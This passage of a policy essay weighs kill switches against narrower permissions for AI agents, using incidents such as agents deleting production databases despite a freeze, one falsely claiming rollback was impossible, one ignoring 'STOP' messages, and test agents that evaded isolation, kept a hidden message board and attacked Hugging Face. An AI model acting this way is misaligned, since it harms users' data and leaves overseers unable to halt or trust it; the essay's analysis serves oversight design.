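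A stop button would probably not have helped, because the deletion was over before Lemkin could react, but restricting the agent's permissions would have. The freeze evidently depended on the model obeying it, and an agent working on software still in development could change the live service's database. Replit's chief executive said this should never be possible, and the company began automatically separating development and live databases. The agent had also told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data himself, which is a good reason for a stop interface to take its status reports from the affected systems rather than the model.

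A stop button would have helped even less in the April 2026 deletion that Lieu cites. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes reservation and payment software for car-rental firms. The deletion took nine seconds and a single call to Railway, the company's cloud host. Halting the agent after that call would not have prevented the deletion.

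Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent was trying to fix something unrelated when it found a long-lived token on the user's machine. The token gave access to the whole account. Railway offered narrower tokens, but the process for creating one didn't make the choice obvious. Users who deleted data through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, while a deletion through the API took effect immediately. Crane, the founder of PocketOS, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the API call had deleted the backups too. Railway says they only looked unavailable, and it recovered the data.

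A token that was limited to the task or had already expired would probably have prevented this loss. Railway responded by extending the 48-hour delay to its API. The delay is attractive because nobody has to predict which deletions will be mistakes. Railway's newer interface offers agents only a fixed set of tools, but an agent could still use a permitted tool on the wrong project. Abdelwahab therefore goes too far in claiming that an agent connected through that interface can't "go rogue".

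A stop would have made more difference in February 2026, when OpenClaw began deleting the email of Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's "superintelligence" lab (Krebs on Security, 2026). Yue said she had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and to take no action until she told it to (Willison, 2026). Her inbox was so large that the program had to compact the conversation, and her instruction disappeared in the process.

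At 6:01 pm, a Meta AI director wrote "Do not do that" to an AI agent, and at 6:03 she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". These were only chat messages, and the agent kept executing commands. She had to run to the computer hosting it and kill every process there, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

A stop command that worked from her phone would have saved the messages that the agent deleted after 6:01. Read-only access would have saved all the deleted messages, and it would have been enough at that stage because she wanted only suggestions. But she would eventually have had to grant deletion rights or delete the messages herself. An approval gate in the program that let the agent delete only the messages she had approved would have worked at both stages.

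Permissions do better than stops in all three cases, but the sample is biased toward sudden, complete losses because those make the news. In October 2026, for example, an agent reportedly erased the final cut of a whole season of a Swedish reality show (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports that the agent had access to the production server. An agent that sends slightly wrong invoices for a month would attract much less attention, and a stop on the second day would prevent most of the harm.

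### Who answers for the agent

Another objection, made by Popovski in *AI kill switch no silver bullet*, an article for the Governance Institute of Australia, is that a "big red button" mentality undermines accountability. An organisation with a button can feel safe without having decided who answers for the agent or whether it should have been given its powers. If the law requires developers to supply the button, businesses that use agents may also come to see a misbehaving agent as the developer's problem.

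Popovski wants boards and executives to approve a statement of authority for each agent, covering the decisions it may make, its thresholds, what triggers escalation and what only humans may decide. The shop's statement might allow orders of up to $200 from listed suppliers, send anything larger to the owner, and name the manager responsible for the results. After an incident, the shop could then check whether the agent had acted within its authority.

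This is a strong argument against a law that requires only a stop button. It is weaker against stop controls in general, because a law can require a control and also make somebody responsible for using it, as the European trading rules do. Popovski himself recommends a mandatory fail-safe mechanism for high-risk systems, among other controls, and would keep the kill switch as a last resort.

He gives no evidence that buttons make organisations complacent, but there is some from a related field. Green (2021) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. He concluded that people can't provide the oversight these policies require, so the policies lend legitimacy to flawed systems and let vendors and agencies avoid accountability for the harm. Spatola (2026) reports in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that keeping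 a human in the loop is nonetheless becoming the default safeguard in American rules for public-sector AI.

A stop requirement could easily create false assurance in the same way. A company might present an agent as safe because an employee can halt it, even though no employee could follow the hundreds of tool calls it makes.

But Green's finding probably counts more heavily against approval gates, which are a preventive measure. The policies he studied mostly require a person to judge an algorithm's output, and approval gates require much the same. An owner who has to approve fifty orders a day will soon approve them without reading them. Noticing that forty identical orders are a mistake takes less judgement, provided somebody is watching.

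Green proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and then submit both to public review before adopting the algorithm. A similar rule for AI agents could require a company to test whether its staff can spot and halt a misbehaving agent before counting them as a safeguard. The company could test its approval gates in the same way.

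### Limits fail too

Supporters of a stop requirement can point to the Hugging Face break-in, which began with a failure of containment. Perez recounts that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents found a way to communicate, although the company had meant to isolate them from one another, and 700 of them took part in the attack. Hugging Face itself stopped the intrusion, without knowing where it came from. OpenAI took another four days to trace it to its own agents, so a switch at OpenAI would have been no use against the intrusion until someone there knew to press it.

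Limits also can't prevent an agent from misusing access that its task requires. An agent that buys stock must be able to spend money, and each of the forty paper orders might go to an approved supplier at the normal price. A spending limit high enough for the busiest week allows a lot of waste in a quiet week.

Process plants and machine builders use both prevention and stop buttons. Legislators may also find a stop easier to specify than a limit on access, because a rule such as "starts no new actions within 30 seconds" means the same for every agent, while the access an agent needs depends on its task. The Agent Control Standard, whose donation OWASP announced in September 2026, is meant to help enforce limits while an agent runs, which might make rules about access more practical.

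Each kind of protection makes the other work better. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* notes that a kill switch can disrupt an agent's legitimate work. Broad access spreads that disruption further. If the shop's agent uses the owner's login, revoking that login also locks out the owner. If the agent has its own login with narrow access, the shop can cut it off with little disruption and will probably be less reluctant to do so.

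A safe state is partly preventive. Somebody has to decide, before the agent starts, what access it should keep if its monitoring fails. An agent that drops to read-only access at that point won't place an order that nobody can stop.

### What would settle the order of priorities

Better incident records would answer much of this question. For each incident, investigators would need to know when the harm began, when somebody could first have noticed it, when it ended, and whether the agent used access that its task didn't require. A human-ordered stop could have prevented at most the harm that occurred after somebody could have noticed it, and narrower permissions could have prevented at most the harm done through unnecessary access.

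Narrower permissions would probably have prevented all of the damage in the PocketOS case, where a stop could have prevented none of it. If the shop's contractor could have noticed the duplicate paper orders after the fifth, an immediate stop would have prevented the other 35. Narrower permissions would not have prevented any of them, because ordering paper is the agent's job. Lawmakers should start with permissions if most serious losses resemble the PocketOS case, and with the stop interface if most resemble the paper orders.

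Perez has coded some 1,400 incidents, partly for whether a stop was feasible, which would help show how often a stop button could have worked. The benefit of prevention is harder to measure because successful prevention leaves no incident to record. Infosecurity Magazine reports that prompt injection, which tops OWASP's list, would not make the top ten on incident numbers alone. OWASP attributes this to security teams fighting it so hard that few clean examples reach public databases. Incident records may therefore undervalue the preventive limits that work best.

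Approval gates are easier to study, because a company could mix harmful requests in with the genuine ones its reviewers see and count how many they reject at their normal working speed. If reviewers approved half of the harmful requests, a law should rely much less on approval and more on permissions, delayed deletion and a working stop.

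## Can one command stop an agent spread across several firms?

A standard stop interface and a federal shutdown order both depend on being able to halt a whole agent with a command given in one place. That is far from certain for the stock-ordering agent, whose program, model and queued orders may be on three different firms' computers. Perez argues that a halt at any single point won't stop such a system. He is mostly right, although a halt at one of these points comes closer to stopping the whole system than he acknowledges.

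### Six places to interrupt an agent

Perez identifies at least six sites where somebody can interrupt a running agent. No single company controls all of them.

| Site | What a halt achieves | What can continue | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | No new output | Instructions the model has already issued | Model provider |
| Interfaces to tools and services | The agent loses that tool | The program, which may retry or find another route | Deployer |
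| The program's server | The program stops | The model, and the program itself if it restarts elsewhere | Deployer or cloud company |
| The model's servers | The model stops answering | The program, with tool calls already issued | Model provider |
| The chips | Computation on those chips stops | Anything that runs on other chips | Chip maker or regulator |
| The power supply | The equipment goes off | Effects the agent has already produced elsewhere | Power company or data centre |

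Suppose the contractor tries to stop the duplicate paper orders on Sunday. If the model's provider blocks the shop's account, the model produces nothing more, but the program can still submit any order the model has already requested. If the cloud company shuts down the program's server, the orders stop until a person or an automatic restart launches the program on another machine. If the supplier closes the shop's account, the program may send the same order by email.

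Perez counts the model and its servers as separate sites, but the provider usually controls both. The shop would see the same result either way. The main difference seems to be how many other customers lose service.

The chips and the power supply are harder to use for an emergency stop. Export controls let governments restrict who acquires advanced chips, but not what the chips do once they are running. Cutting the power stops everything on the machine, may corrupt the logs that investigators need, and does not cancel orders already sent.

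For a narrow agent, the tool interfaces are probably the best single place to act, because every order, payment and email must pass through one of them. Perez's warning that the program may find another route applies only if a route stays open. Finding every credential the agent holds is the hard part, but if the shop revokes them all, the program has almost nothing left to use, even if it keeps running.

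### Narrow stops and broad ones

Feldgoise and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a similar analysis in November 2026. They divide the technology behind an AI system into levels, from hardware and buildings up to software and communications. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", the organisations with technical control over the switch. These organisations may be neither the developer nor the owner of the AI system.

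Their analysis includes the network, which isn't one of Perez's six sites. A network operator could block a single internet address or cut the connections between many. Every level offers a similar choice between narrow and broad action, such as disconnecting one chip or an entire data centre.

A broader stop causes more disruption but isn't necessarily more complete. Switching off the data centre that hosts the shop's program would cut off every other customer there, but the supplier would still process the midnight order.

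CSET advises policymakers to match the switch to the incident. If someone is misusing a commercial model, blocking that person's internet address or API access may be enough. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its deployer's knowledge may take several broad interventions and more coordination between the companies that carry them out. Before ordering a stop, officials would need to know where the incident is coming from and which intervention would halt it with the least disruption. They would also need to know who owns that switch, how to reach them and how to verify the result.

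This advice is a reason not to pass a law that specifies a single switch, but it is compatible with a law under which one decision triggers several commands, as in the EU's trading rules.

### Passing the stop on

Which agents a stop command can reach depends on whose agents are involved. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent and can act on all of them. Under federated governance, several organisations put agents into a shared environment with agreed rules, such as a marketplace. In open environments, agents work over public infrastructure and no central authority governs them. An organisation loses its "unilateral reach" once other firms' agents are involved.

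The shop can stop its own sub-agents because it issued their credentials. A supplier's sales agent uses the supplier's credentials, so the shop can only ask it to cancel, and it may decline. That agent may meanwhile have asked a haulier's agent to book a lorry. The shop might not know that the haulier is involved, so the supplier would have to pass the cancellation on and report back what had stopped. A marketplace could require this in its rules, but nobody can impose it on the open internet.

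EU law does little to fill the gap. Perez describes the duties it places on the different firms as a chain of notifications in which nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped running.

Even a well-designed relay would miss some agents. Suppose each of 20 agents has a 99% chance of receiving a stop command and halting. If failures are independent, the chance that all 20 halt is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. With 700 agents, each 99.9% reliable, all of them would halt only about half the time (0.999⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 0.50). Short-lived permissions would eventually cut off any agents the command missed.

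### Agents that nobody has listed

A command addressed to "all sub-agents" works only if some record shows which sub-agents exist. Suppose an employee once set up a trial version of the purchasing agent on a laptop and gave it a separate login to one supplier. The trial version isn't on the shop's list of agents, so the stop command doesn't reach it. Revoking the main agent's login doesn't stop the trial version's orders either, because it uses its own login. An inventory for stopping agents therefore has to list credentials as well as programs.

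Agents could also carry identification. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each instance of an AI system, roughly one per chat session rather than one per product. The ID would include a unique identifier and other information, such as the deployer's name, past incidents, and links to the instance that created this one and to any instances it created. A stop command addressed to the original agent could follow these links to all its descendants, including sub-agents that exist for only a few seconds.

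Existing identifiers are too coarse to single out one agent across several firms. An API token usually identifies a user or a device and can't show that the same agent is active on two services. A program can attach an AI system's name to its requests, but an attacker can copy the name. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), a later paper led by Chan, compares agent IDs to the process IDs in an operating system, which let an administrator monitor and restrict one program without affecting the others.

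An ID is useful only if the recipient can trust it. Chan and colleagues list three attacks: altering an ID on its way to the recipient, forging one in someone else's name, and attaching a genuine ID to a different agent. Digital signatures can expose forgeries, but attackers can still steal IDs or use them to single out a particular agent or its user.

Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments with IDs, mostly where agents make payments or contact people. They would still let agents without IDs use services, though a payment service, for instance, might slow down their requests. That is sensible for an untried scheme, but IDs would then not produce a complete inventory of agents. Someone who runs an agent on a home computer also has no deployer to issue an ID or vouch for the agent.

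### Who stopped the agents in July 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face involved a problem with stopping agents as well as a failure to contain them. The 1,200 agents involved had exchanged 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, according to METR and Redwood Research, two AI-safety research groups that investigated (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

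OpenAI had already interrupted these communications once without realising it. In early July, the agents' activity crashed the shared software store they were using as their message board. The security team rebuilt the store, which also wiped the board. OpenAI then resumed its tests, and by 8 July the agents had a new board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Another team had seen some of this activity in late May, but the leaders handling the outage did not know about the board. Perez counts the shared channel as another stop site, and none of the laws he surveyed addresses it.

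Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack on its systems. Its AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion, and staff closed the entry points, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the exposed credentials, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the material. It then used an open-weight model on its own computers to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 logged events within hours. The reconstruction didn't reveal whose agents they were, and when the company published its account on 16 July, it still didn't know which model powered them.

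On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach at Hugging Face had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's own agents were still active inside OpenAI, where they went on to gain administrator access to a research cluster. An alert on 19 July led staff to begin stopping the test runs. On 20 July, nine days after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers, staff linked them to the breach. OpenAI later deactivated the research model that had driven most of the attack (OpenAI, 2026).

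Technical control was less of a problem here than it would be with agents from several firms. OpenAI ran the model and the tests, so a single order to end the tests would probably have halted most of the 700 attacking agents, if anyone there had known to give it. Hugging Face knew it was under attack but could only remove the agents from its own systems.

Even an early stop order might have left part of the attack running, because the agents had used accounts on four other services, one as a relay and another to store data. Hugging Face also found that the software controlling the attack moved itself between public services.

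Agent IDs would probably not have identified the attackers sooner. The agents were using other people's credentials, and a scheme that admits agents without IDs would have admitted them too. A confidential register might have helped more, if it had let Hugging Face send the attack's technical traces to every large developer and the developers had been required to check their logs for those traces.

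### Stops built into hardware

A control built into the chips could work even if the company running a model refused to stop it. Perez describes several designs. A 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security would add a security module to each chip, and the module would need a periodically renewed licence key to keep the chip working. In 2025, James Petrie and Onni Aarne proposed a version that uses firmware, the software built into a device, and would require the chip to get occasional authorisation from its manufacturer or a regulator. Petrie has also proposed off-switches embedded in AI chips.

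These designs are still proposals, and no law in Perez's survey covers chips in operation. Perez adds that the designs' value depends on who decides whether to renew a licence and on what evidence. A regulator that relied on the developer's own account of its model would be little better off with them.

The length of the licence is also a problem. A chip on a weekly licence could run for up to seven days after the regulator decided to stop it, but if licences lasted only five minutes, a fault in the licensing service could halt every AI system that depends on those chips. One chip can serve many customers, so a lapse might stop a hospital's agent along with the shop's. The agent program would keep running in any case, because it doesn't need a specialised chip.

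Nvidia has announced a two-part platform that is closer to practical use, described in *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* (Lacsina, 2026). OpenShell, which is open-source and already widely available, runs agents in isolated environments and blocks their access to any file, network, tool or credential that their policy doesn't allow. Sentry monitors the agents from a separate Nvidia processor, the BlueField-4. Nvidia says Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if the agent tries to cross its boundaries.

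Sentry runs on separate hardware, so an agent that took over its own server would not automatically control the watchdog. But Sentry enforces boundaries that somebody has set in advance, so it would not stop the forty paper orders if the shop's policy allowed orders to that supplier. It also works only where its hardware is installed, so it could not reach a sub-agent on another company's ordinary server.

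### Duties on every firm that can stop an agent

Perez proposes that the law require whoever controls each site to maintain the ability to stop an agent there, and to do so when ordered. He would also let the agency that oversees an AI system issue emergency orders to infrastructure firms when necessary to avert serious, imminent harm. These firms might include compute providers, model hosts, and operators of the gateways that carry agents' requests to tools.

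No AI law that he surveyed covers this infrastructure. Orders under the AI Kill Switch Act would go to the company that operates the AI system. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have gone somewhat further by requiring some operators of computing clusters to be able to shut down the models they hosted.

Under Perez's proposal, an order would have to give reasons, identify the activity to be stopped and limit the disruption to other users. It would expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was necessary. It would also have to set the conditions for resuming and name who may certify that the company has met them. Anyone affected could get a prompt review. The expiry date and the conditions for resuming would fix two of the gaps in the House bill.

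He also wants an interruption plan that binds every firm whose help would be needed to stop the agent, and he wants it in place before the agent goes into use. The response to the Conficker computer worm, which began spreading in November 2008, shows why voluntary help may not be enough. Antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers worked together to contain it, but one participant recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". The EU's AI Act already makes providers of high-risk systems sign agreements with their suppliers about the information and technical access needed for compliance. Requiring those agreements to cover help with a stop would be a fairly small change.

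A small shop couldn't negotiate such a plan with its cloud company and model provider, so the larger firms would have to put standard terms in all their contracts. An infrastructure firm may know only that a customer has rented a server, not what the agent on it is doing, so an order would have to specify an account, a server or an address. In July, officials could not have supplied those details for OpenAI's systems until somebody had traced the agents. A national agency would also struggle to enforce an order against a host abroad.

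The duties look most worthwhile for model providers, gateways and hosting companies, because these firms can usually cut off one customer without affecting the others. Applying them to power companies would add little, because a power company can't switch off the shop's agent without switching off everything else in the building. Chip makers could do little to meet such a duty until licensed chips exist.

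### A trial of the single command

Testers could find out how often one command is enough by building an agent and keeping a full record of its parts. They might give a purchasing agent a backup model from a different provider, an order queued for later and 20 sub-agents spread over three companies. They would also leave one sub-agent off the inventory and give another its own credentials. An operator who knows none of this would send a single stop command. Observers at the suppliers, the bank and the email service would record every action that arrived after the deadline for stopping, since the agent's status reports would miss the unlisted sub-agent.

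The command would pass a run only if no part of the agent took a new action after the deadline and the queued order did not go through. If it passed 300 independent runs without a failure, the testers could be about 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time under those conditions (3 ÷ 300 = 0.01). They should repeat the trial with one of the three companies offline, because a stop that depends on all of them can be no more reliable than the least reliable one.

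A single command would probably work well if one company issued all the credentials, but badly if each issued its own. Both arrangements would be worth testing again with permissions that expire every five minutes and that only listed agents can renew. The unlisted sub-agent should then stop within five minutes, even if nobody finds it.

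## What counts as a safe state for a software agent?

Even a command that reaches every part of an agent may halt it at a bad moment. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to stop in a "safe state" but doesn't define the term. Turning an agent off is safe enough if it only drafts text, but other software can cause serious harm after it is stopped, as cars and trains have.

### Stopped cars and a runaway train

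Engineers of driverless cars call their safe state the "minimal risk condition". BSI, Britain's national standards body, defines it in *Minimal risk condition* (2023) as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a collision or other loss when a trip cannot continue. Its practical meaning depends heavily on where the car operates. The name is misleading because, as the vehicle-safety researcher Philip Koopman points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), the risk need not be minimal in any objective sense.

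Koopman reconstructs a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her in front of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked hard, ran over her and stopped. Its software had misclassified the crash as a side impact, and about a twentieth of a second later the car set off again to reach the minimal risk condition by pulling over to the side of the road. It dragged her about 20 feet. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already moving.

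Koopman thinks the car should have waited briefly for those staff, even if that meant blocking the road. He suggests that earlier criticism of stranded robotaxis may have encouraged Cruise's designers to get cars out of the way quickly.

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog. Frances Wang's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) reports that city officials cited company data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes.

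Stationary cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire itself, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and once waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

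It is sensible for one self-driving car to stop and request help when it can't determine how to proceed, but hundreds of cars doing so at once can jam a city. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith has argued for four years, including in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, that the definition of a minimal risk condition should set a minimum standard. He distinguishes reaching that condition from pausing in an active traffic lane where a human driver would not.

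Waymo can now send instructions to its whole fleet during a regional outage, so cars don't have to request guidance at each dark signal. This fixed one cause of the jams. After more gridlock on 4 July 2026, the mayor asked for statewide standards for emergencies and major events (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). In November, Waymo paused its service again because cars had got stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026).

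A stopped system can also become unsafe over time. On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked an oil train on a slope above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic and left one locomotive running to keep the air brakes supplied. That locomotive caught fire, and firefighters shut it down with the emergency fuel cut-off, in keeping with railway instructions, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054*. The fire went out, but with the locomotive off, the brakes began to lose air. Shortly before 1 am the train rolled away and derailed in the town centre, where the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

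The engineer had set seven hand brakes, but the train needed at least 17, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary*. He had tested them with the locomotive's air brakes still on, so the test could not reveal the shortfall. The train also had automatic brakes that respond to a drop in pressure, but the pressure fell too slowly to trigger them.

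An emergency stop can help control a locomotive fire but also shut off the compressor that supplies the air brakes, which may let the train roll away. A safe state must last without anything the stop switches off, and testers must check it with those things off. For example, if a supplier sends a shop twenty boxes of paper every Monday unless the shop's stock-ordering agent declines them, switching off the agent would cause more paper to arrive.

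### What a halted program leaves behind

A program that stops partway through a change can leave records that contradict each other, such as stock deducted from one warehouse but not yet added to another. It can also leave a file locked. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which an interrupted operation in Git, a tool for tracking versions of code, left a lock file that made the next attempt fail. Customers may also keep waiting for a reply that nobody else knows they need.

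The most awkward problem after a stop is uncertainty about whether an action happened. If a stop ends the program after it has sent a payment but before the bank replies, the program's record shows no payment. Sah and colleagues studied the same ambiguity by letting actions succeed and then dropping the reply. Two small open-weight models completed 84% of normal runs, but when a reply went missing, they recovered in 47% of the cases they could otherwise complete. Agents that retried duplicated an action in 53% of trials. Two newer commercial models did no better, recovering in about 21% of cases by retrying.

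The most effective remedy was for the services the agents used to support idempotency keys. An agent attaches one of these unique numbers to each request, and the service ignores any repeat. When every service in the test supported them, the commercial models recovered in 97% of cases and made no duplicates.

Keys did not help when the fault occurred partway through a multi-step change. On four such tasks, three of the four recovery methods never worked. The fourth checked the service's state before retrying and recovered in 26% of cases. The services were simulated and there were few tasks, but the results are a good reason to let an agent finish or abandon a step cleanly whenever there is time.

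### Undoing what the agent has done

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the work at one moment, and rollback means returning to it. Restoring only part of the work creates new errors. If the ledger goes back to noon but the agent's conversation doesn't, the agent may treat an invoice as paid when the ledger shows it as unpaid. *AgentRewind* (2026) therefore restores the agent's context and its environment together, and keeps a memory of the failed attempt for the agent to use on its next try.

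An atomic transaction prevents the half-finished state. The database makes either all the changes in a group or none of them, so a stop in the middle discards them all. This works well inside one database, but the shop cannot put its bank, suppliers and email into a single transaction. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) extends the idea to an agent's entire task, which takes effect only if it meets the required conditions. Otherwise, the system rolls back the intermediate effects or compensates for them.

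*Cordon* (2026) describes a system that holds back the effects of an agent's tool calls, checks them together, and only then releases the external ones. Stopping the agent before that release should leave outsiders with nothing to deal with. But an agent often needs a real reply, such as a supplier's confirmation, before it can choose its next step.

Rollback can also destroy other people's work. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) tested ways of undoing an agent's edit after someone else had changed the same file. Restoring the saved copy erased the other person's changes every time. Merging the versions preserved changes to a separate paragraph, but someone still had to resolve overlapping changes. In a database test, removing the agent's table made the database look exactly as it had before the agent acted, but it also deleted a row that someone had added later.

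Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration. A full record of the earlier state must exist, whoever undoes the change must already have the authority to write that state back, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. An email to a supplier fails the third condition as soon as it arrives.

When exact restoration is impossible, a compensating action can offset the damage, as a refund does. In 1987, database researchers proposed "sagas", long tasks in which each step has a matching compensation. According to *POLAR* (2026), SagaLLM writes these compensations while it plans an agent's workflow and runs them in reverse order if something fails. But a compensation is a new action with its own risks. A refund may incur a fee, and a supplier can refuse to take goods back. Someone who stops an agent for misjudging payments should not let it decide on the refunds.

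*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of work on long-running agents, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works. Even fewer included a way to reverse effects outside the system, such as payments and deletions.

It is also hard to say which actions are reversible. Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 agent tools on a five-level scale, classing 62% as read-only and 21% in the most severe class, which includes sending content to outsiders. Sufi then reviewed a sample with AI help, and his ratings matched the originals for only 75 of 148 tools. He rated most of the others as harder to undo than the original ratings had. A law that relied on such ratings would need much clearer definitions.

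### Read-only mode, handover and lapsing permissions

Another approach is to limit what the agent can do. Read-only mode is suitable when the monitoring system fails, because the shop's agent can still answer questions about stock.

Read-only mode is less suitable if an attacker controls the agent, because even a request for a web page can leak private information in the address. In recorded test runs, Waghmare and Sufi identified the harmful action in 29 successful attacks. Requiring approval for every action that changed something would have caught 18 of them. Their stricter rule, which also covered web requests made after the agent had read data, caught all 29. A hijacked agent in read-only mode should therefore lose its outgoing connections too.

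Agents can hand over more work than people can handle, as San Francisco found. Suppose a model provider fails and 1,000 agents each hand a task to a team of ten staff, who need three minutes per task. The last task waits almost five hours. Handover is a safe state only if the work can safely wait that long, so the agent should first leave its work in a condition that can wait, then ask for help.

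When permissions lapse unless renewed, much depends on the timing. Suppose each permission lasts five minutes and the monitoring service renews it every minute. A three-minute fault in the service doesn't interrupt the agent, but if the service stays down, the agent loses access no more than five minutes after the last renewal. An expiry time needs no signal to take effect, unlike the brakes at Lac-Mégantic, which needed a sudden drop in pressure.

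The service that performs the action, such as the bank, has to check whether the agent's permission has expired, because a faulty agent program might ignore the expiry time. The monitoring system itself has to renew the permission. If another server renews it automatically, the agent will keep its access even when the monitoring has failed.

Permissions can still expire halfway through a task. Separate expiry times would help. For example, the permission to make payments might expire after five minutes, and the permission to check or cancel them after thirty.

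### Ten invoices

In a hypothetical example, the shop's agent is paying ten invoices of $1,000 each on a Friday afternoon when the owner stops it. It has not started four of the payments, has drafted three in the bank's system, and has sent two that the bank has not yet settled. The remaining payment has settled.

| Invoices | Immediate stop | Controlled stop | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four not started | Unpaid, with no handover | Unpaid, and on a list for the owner | Unpaid until the agent resumes |
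| Three drafted | Drafts remain, and staff could submit them | Drafts deleted | Drafts remain, and the agent could submit them later |
| Two sent but unsettled | Probably settle, perhaps without a record | Cancelled if the bank allows it, otherwise listed as pending | Probably settle during the pause |
| One settled | Paid, but perhaps missing from the ledger | Paid and entered in the ledger | Paid, but perhaps missing from the ledger until the agent resumes |

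The immediate stop protects the money the agent has not yet sent, but it can lead to duplicate payments. Suppose the ledger shows only the settled payment, and on Monday the bookkeeper pays the other nine invoices by hand. The two payments in transit have settled by then, so two suppliers get paid twice. If a colleague also submits the three drafts, the shop overpays by $5,000.

The pause has a similar weakness, because the agent would resume with Friday's information. The agent must check every invoice again with the bank before it pays anything. It also keeps its credentials while paused, so a pause is unsuitable for an emergency.

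The controlled stop leaves the tidiest result but takes perhaps two minutes, which is too long if an attacker is choosing the payees. A separate clean-up program could let the owner cut off the agent at once and still bring its work to an orderly end. This would be ordinary software with no model in it, and its credential would let it read payments, delete drafts and cancel transfers, but not pay anyone. The worst it could do is delay a genuine payment.

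A safe state does not have to be the state before the agent started. None of these stops reverses the settled payment, and if the invoice was genuine, there is no reason to reverse it. If the payment was wrong, the owner can ask for a refund or a credit against the next order.

The program has to write its records before the stop, because an immediate stop leaves no time to do so. Before it sends each payment, it should save the supplier, the amount, the destination account and a unique payment number. Afterwards it should save the bank's reply. When the agent stops, the owner needs the last status the bank confirmed for each payment, the deadline for cancelling it, and a list of any scheduled jobs and working credentials. She should also name someone to deal with the open items. With the payment numbers, the bookkeeper could have found the two missing payments on Monday before paying anyone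 twice.

### Agents that have to keep running

Switching off some agents is dangerous even if every record is in order. Suppose a hospital uses an agent to schedule patients' medicines and somebody stops it at 2 am. The nurses still need to know which doses are due at 3 am. A reasonable safe state would freeze the schedule, print the doses due in the next few hours and call in a pharmacist to handle any changes.

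Suppose an agent sets the output of power stations on a grid. If the agent is stopped, its last instructions might be acceptable for a few minutes, but not through the evening peak. The safe state for such an agent is a simpler service with a time limit, followed by a handover to a longer-term replacement, such as a conventional controller or trained operators.

The backup must not depend on the same model, server or network as the agent, or one fault could disable both. It also has to handle the full load, which Waymo's remote staff could not do during the blackout. Operators should rehearse the switch with the agent fully off, to avoid repeating the mistake in the Lac-Mégantic brake test. Rehearsals also keep people in practice, since a pharmacist who hasn't managed the schedule by hand for two years is a weak backup.

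If an operator cannot show that a backup works, the agent should not have sole control of the service. Exempting the agent from the stop requirement would leave patients or the power grid unprotected when the agent fails on its own.

### One definition or many

No single condition is safe for every agent. Shutting down is right for an agent placing duplicate paper orders but wrong for one working in a hospital ward. One legal definition could still cover both if it required each provider to declare, justify and test a safe state for its own agent.

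In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation relies on a safety case, in which the manufacturer presents evidence that its system is acceptably safe. UNECE's *ADS* (2026), the related proposal for a global technical regulation, calls for simulated, track and road tests, and monitoring after vehicles enter service.

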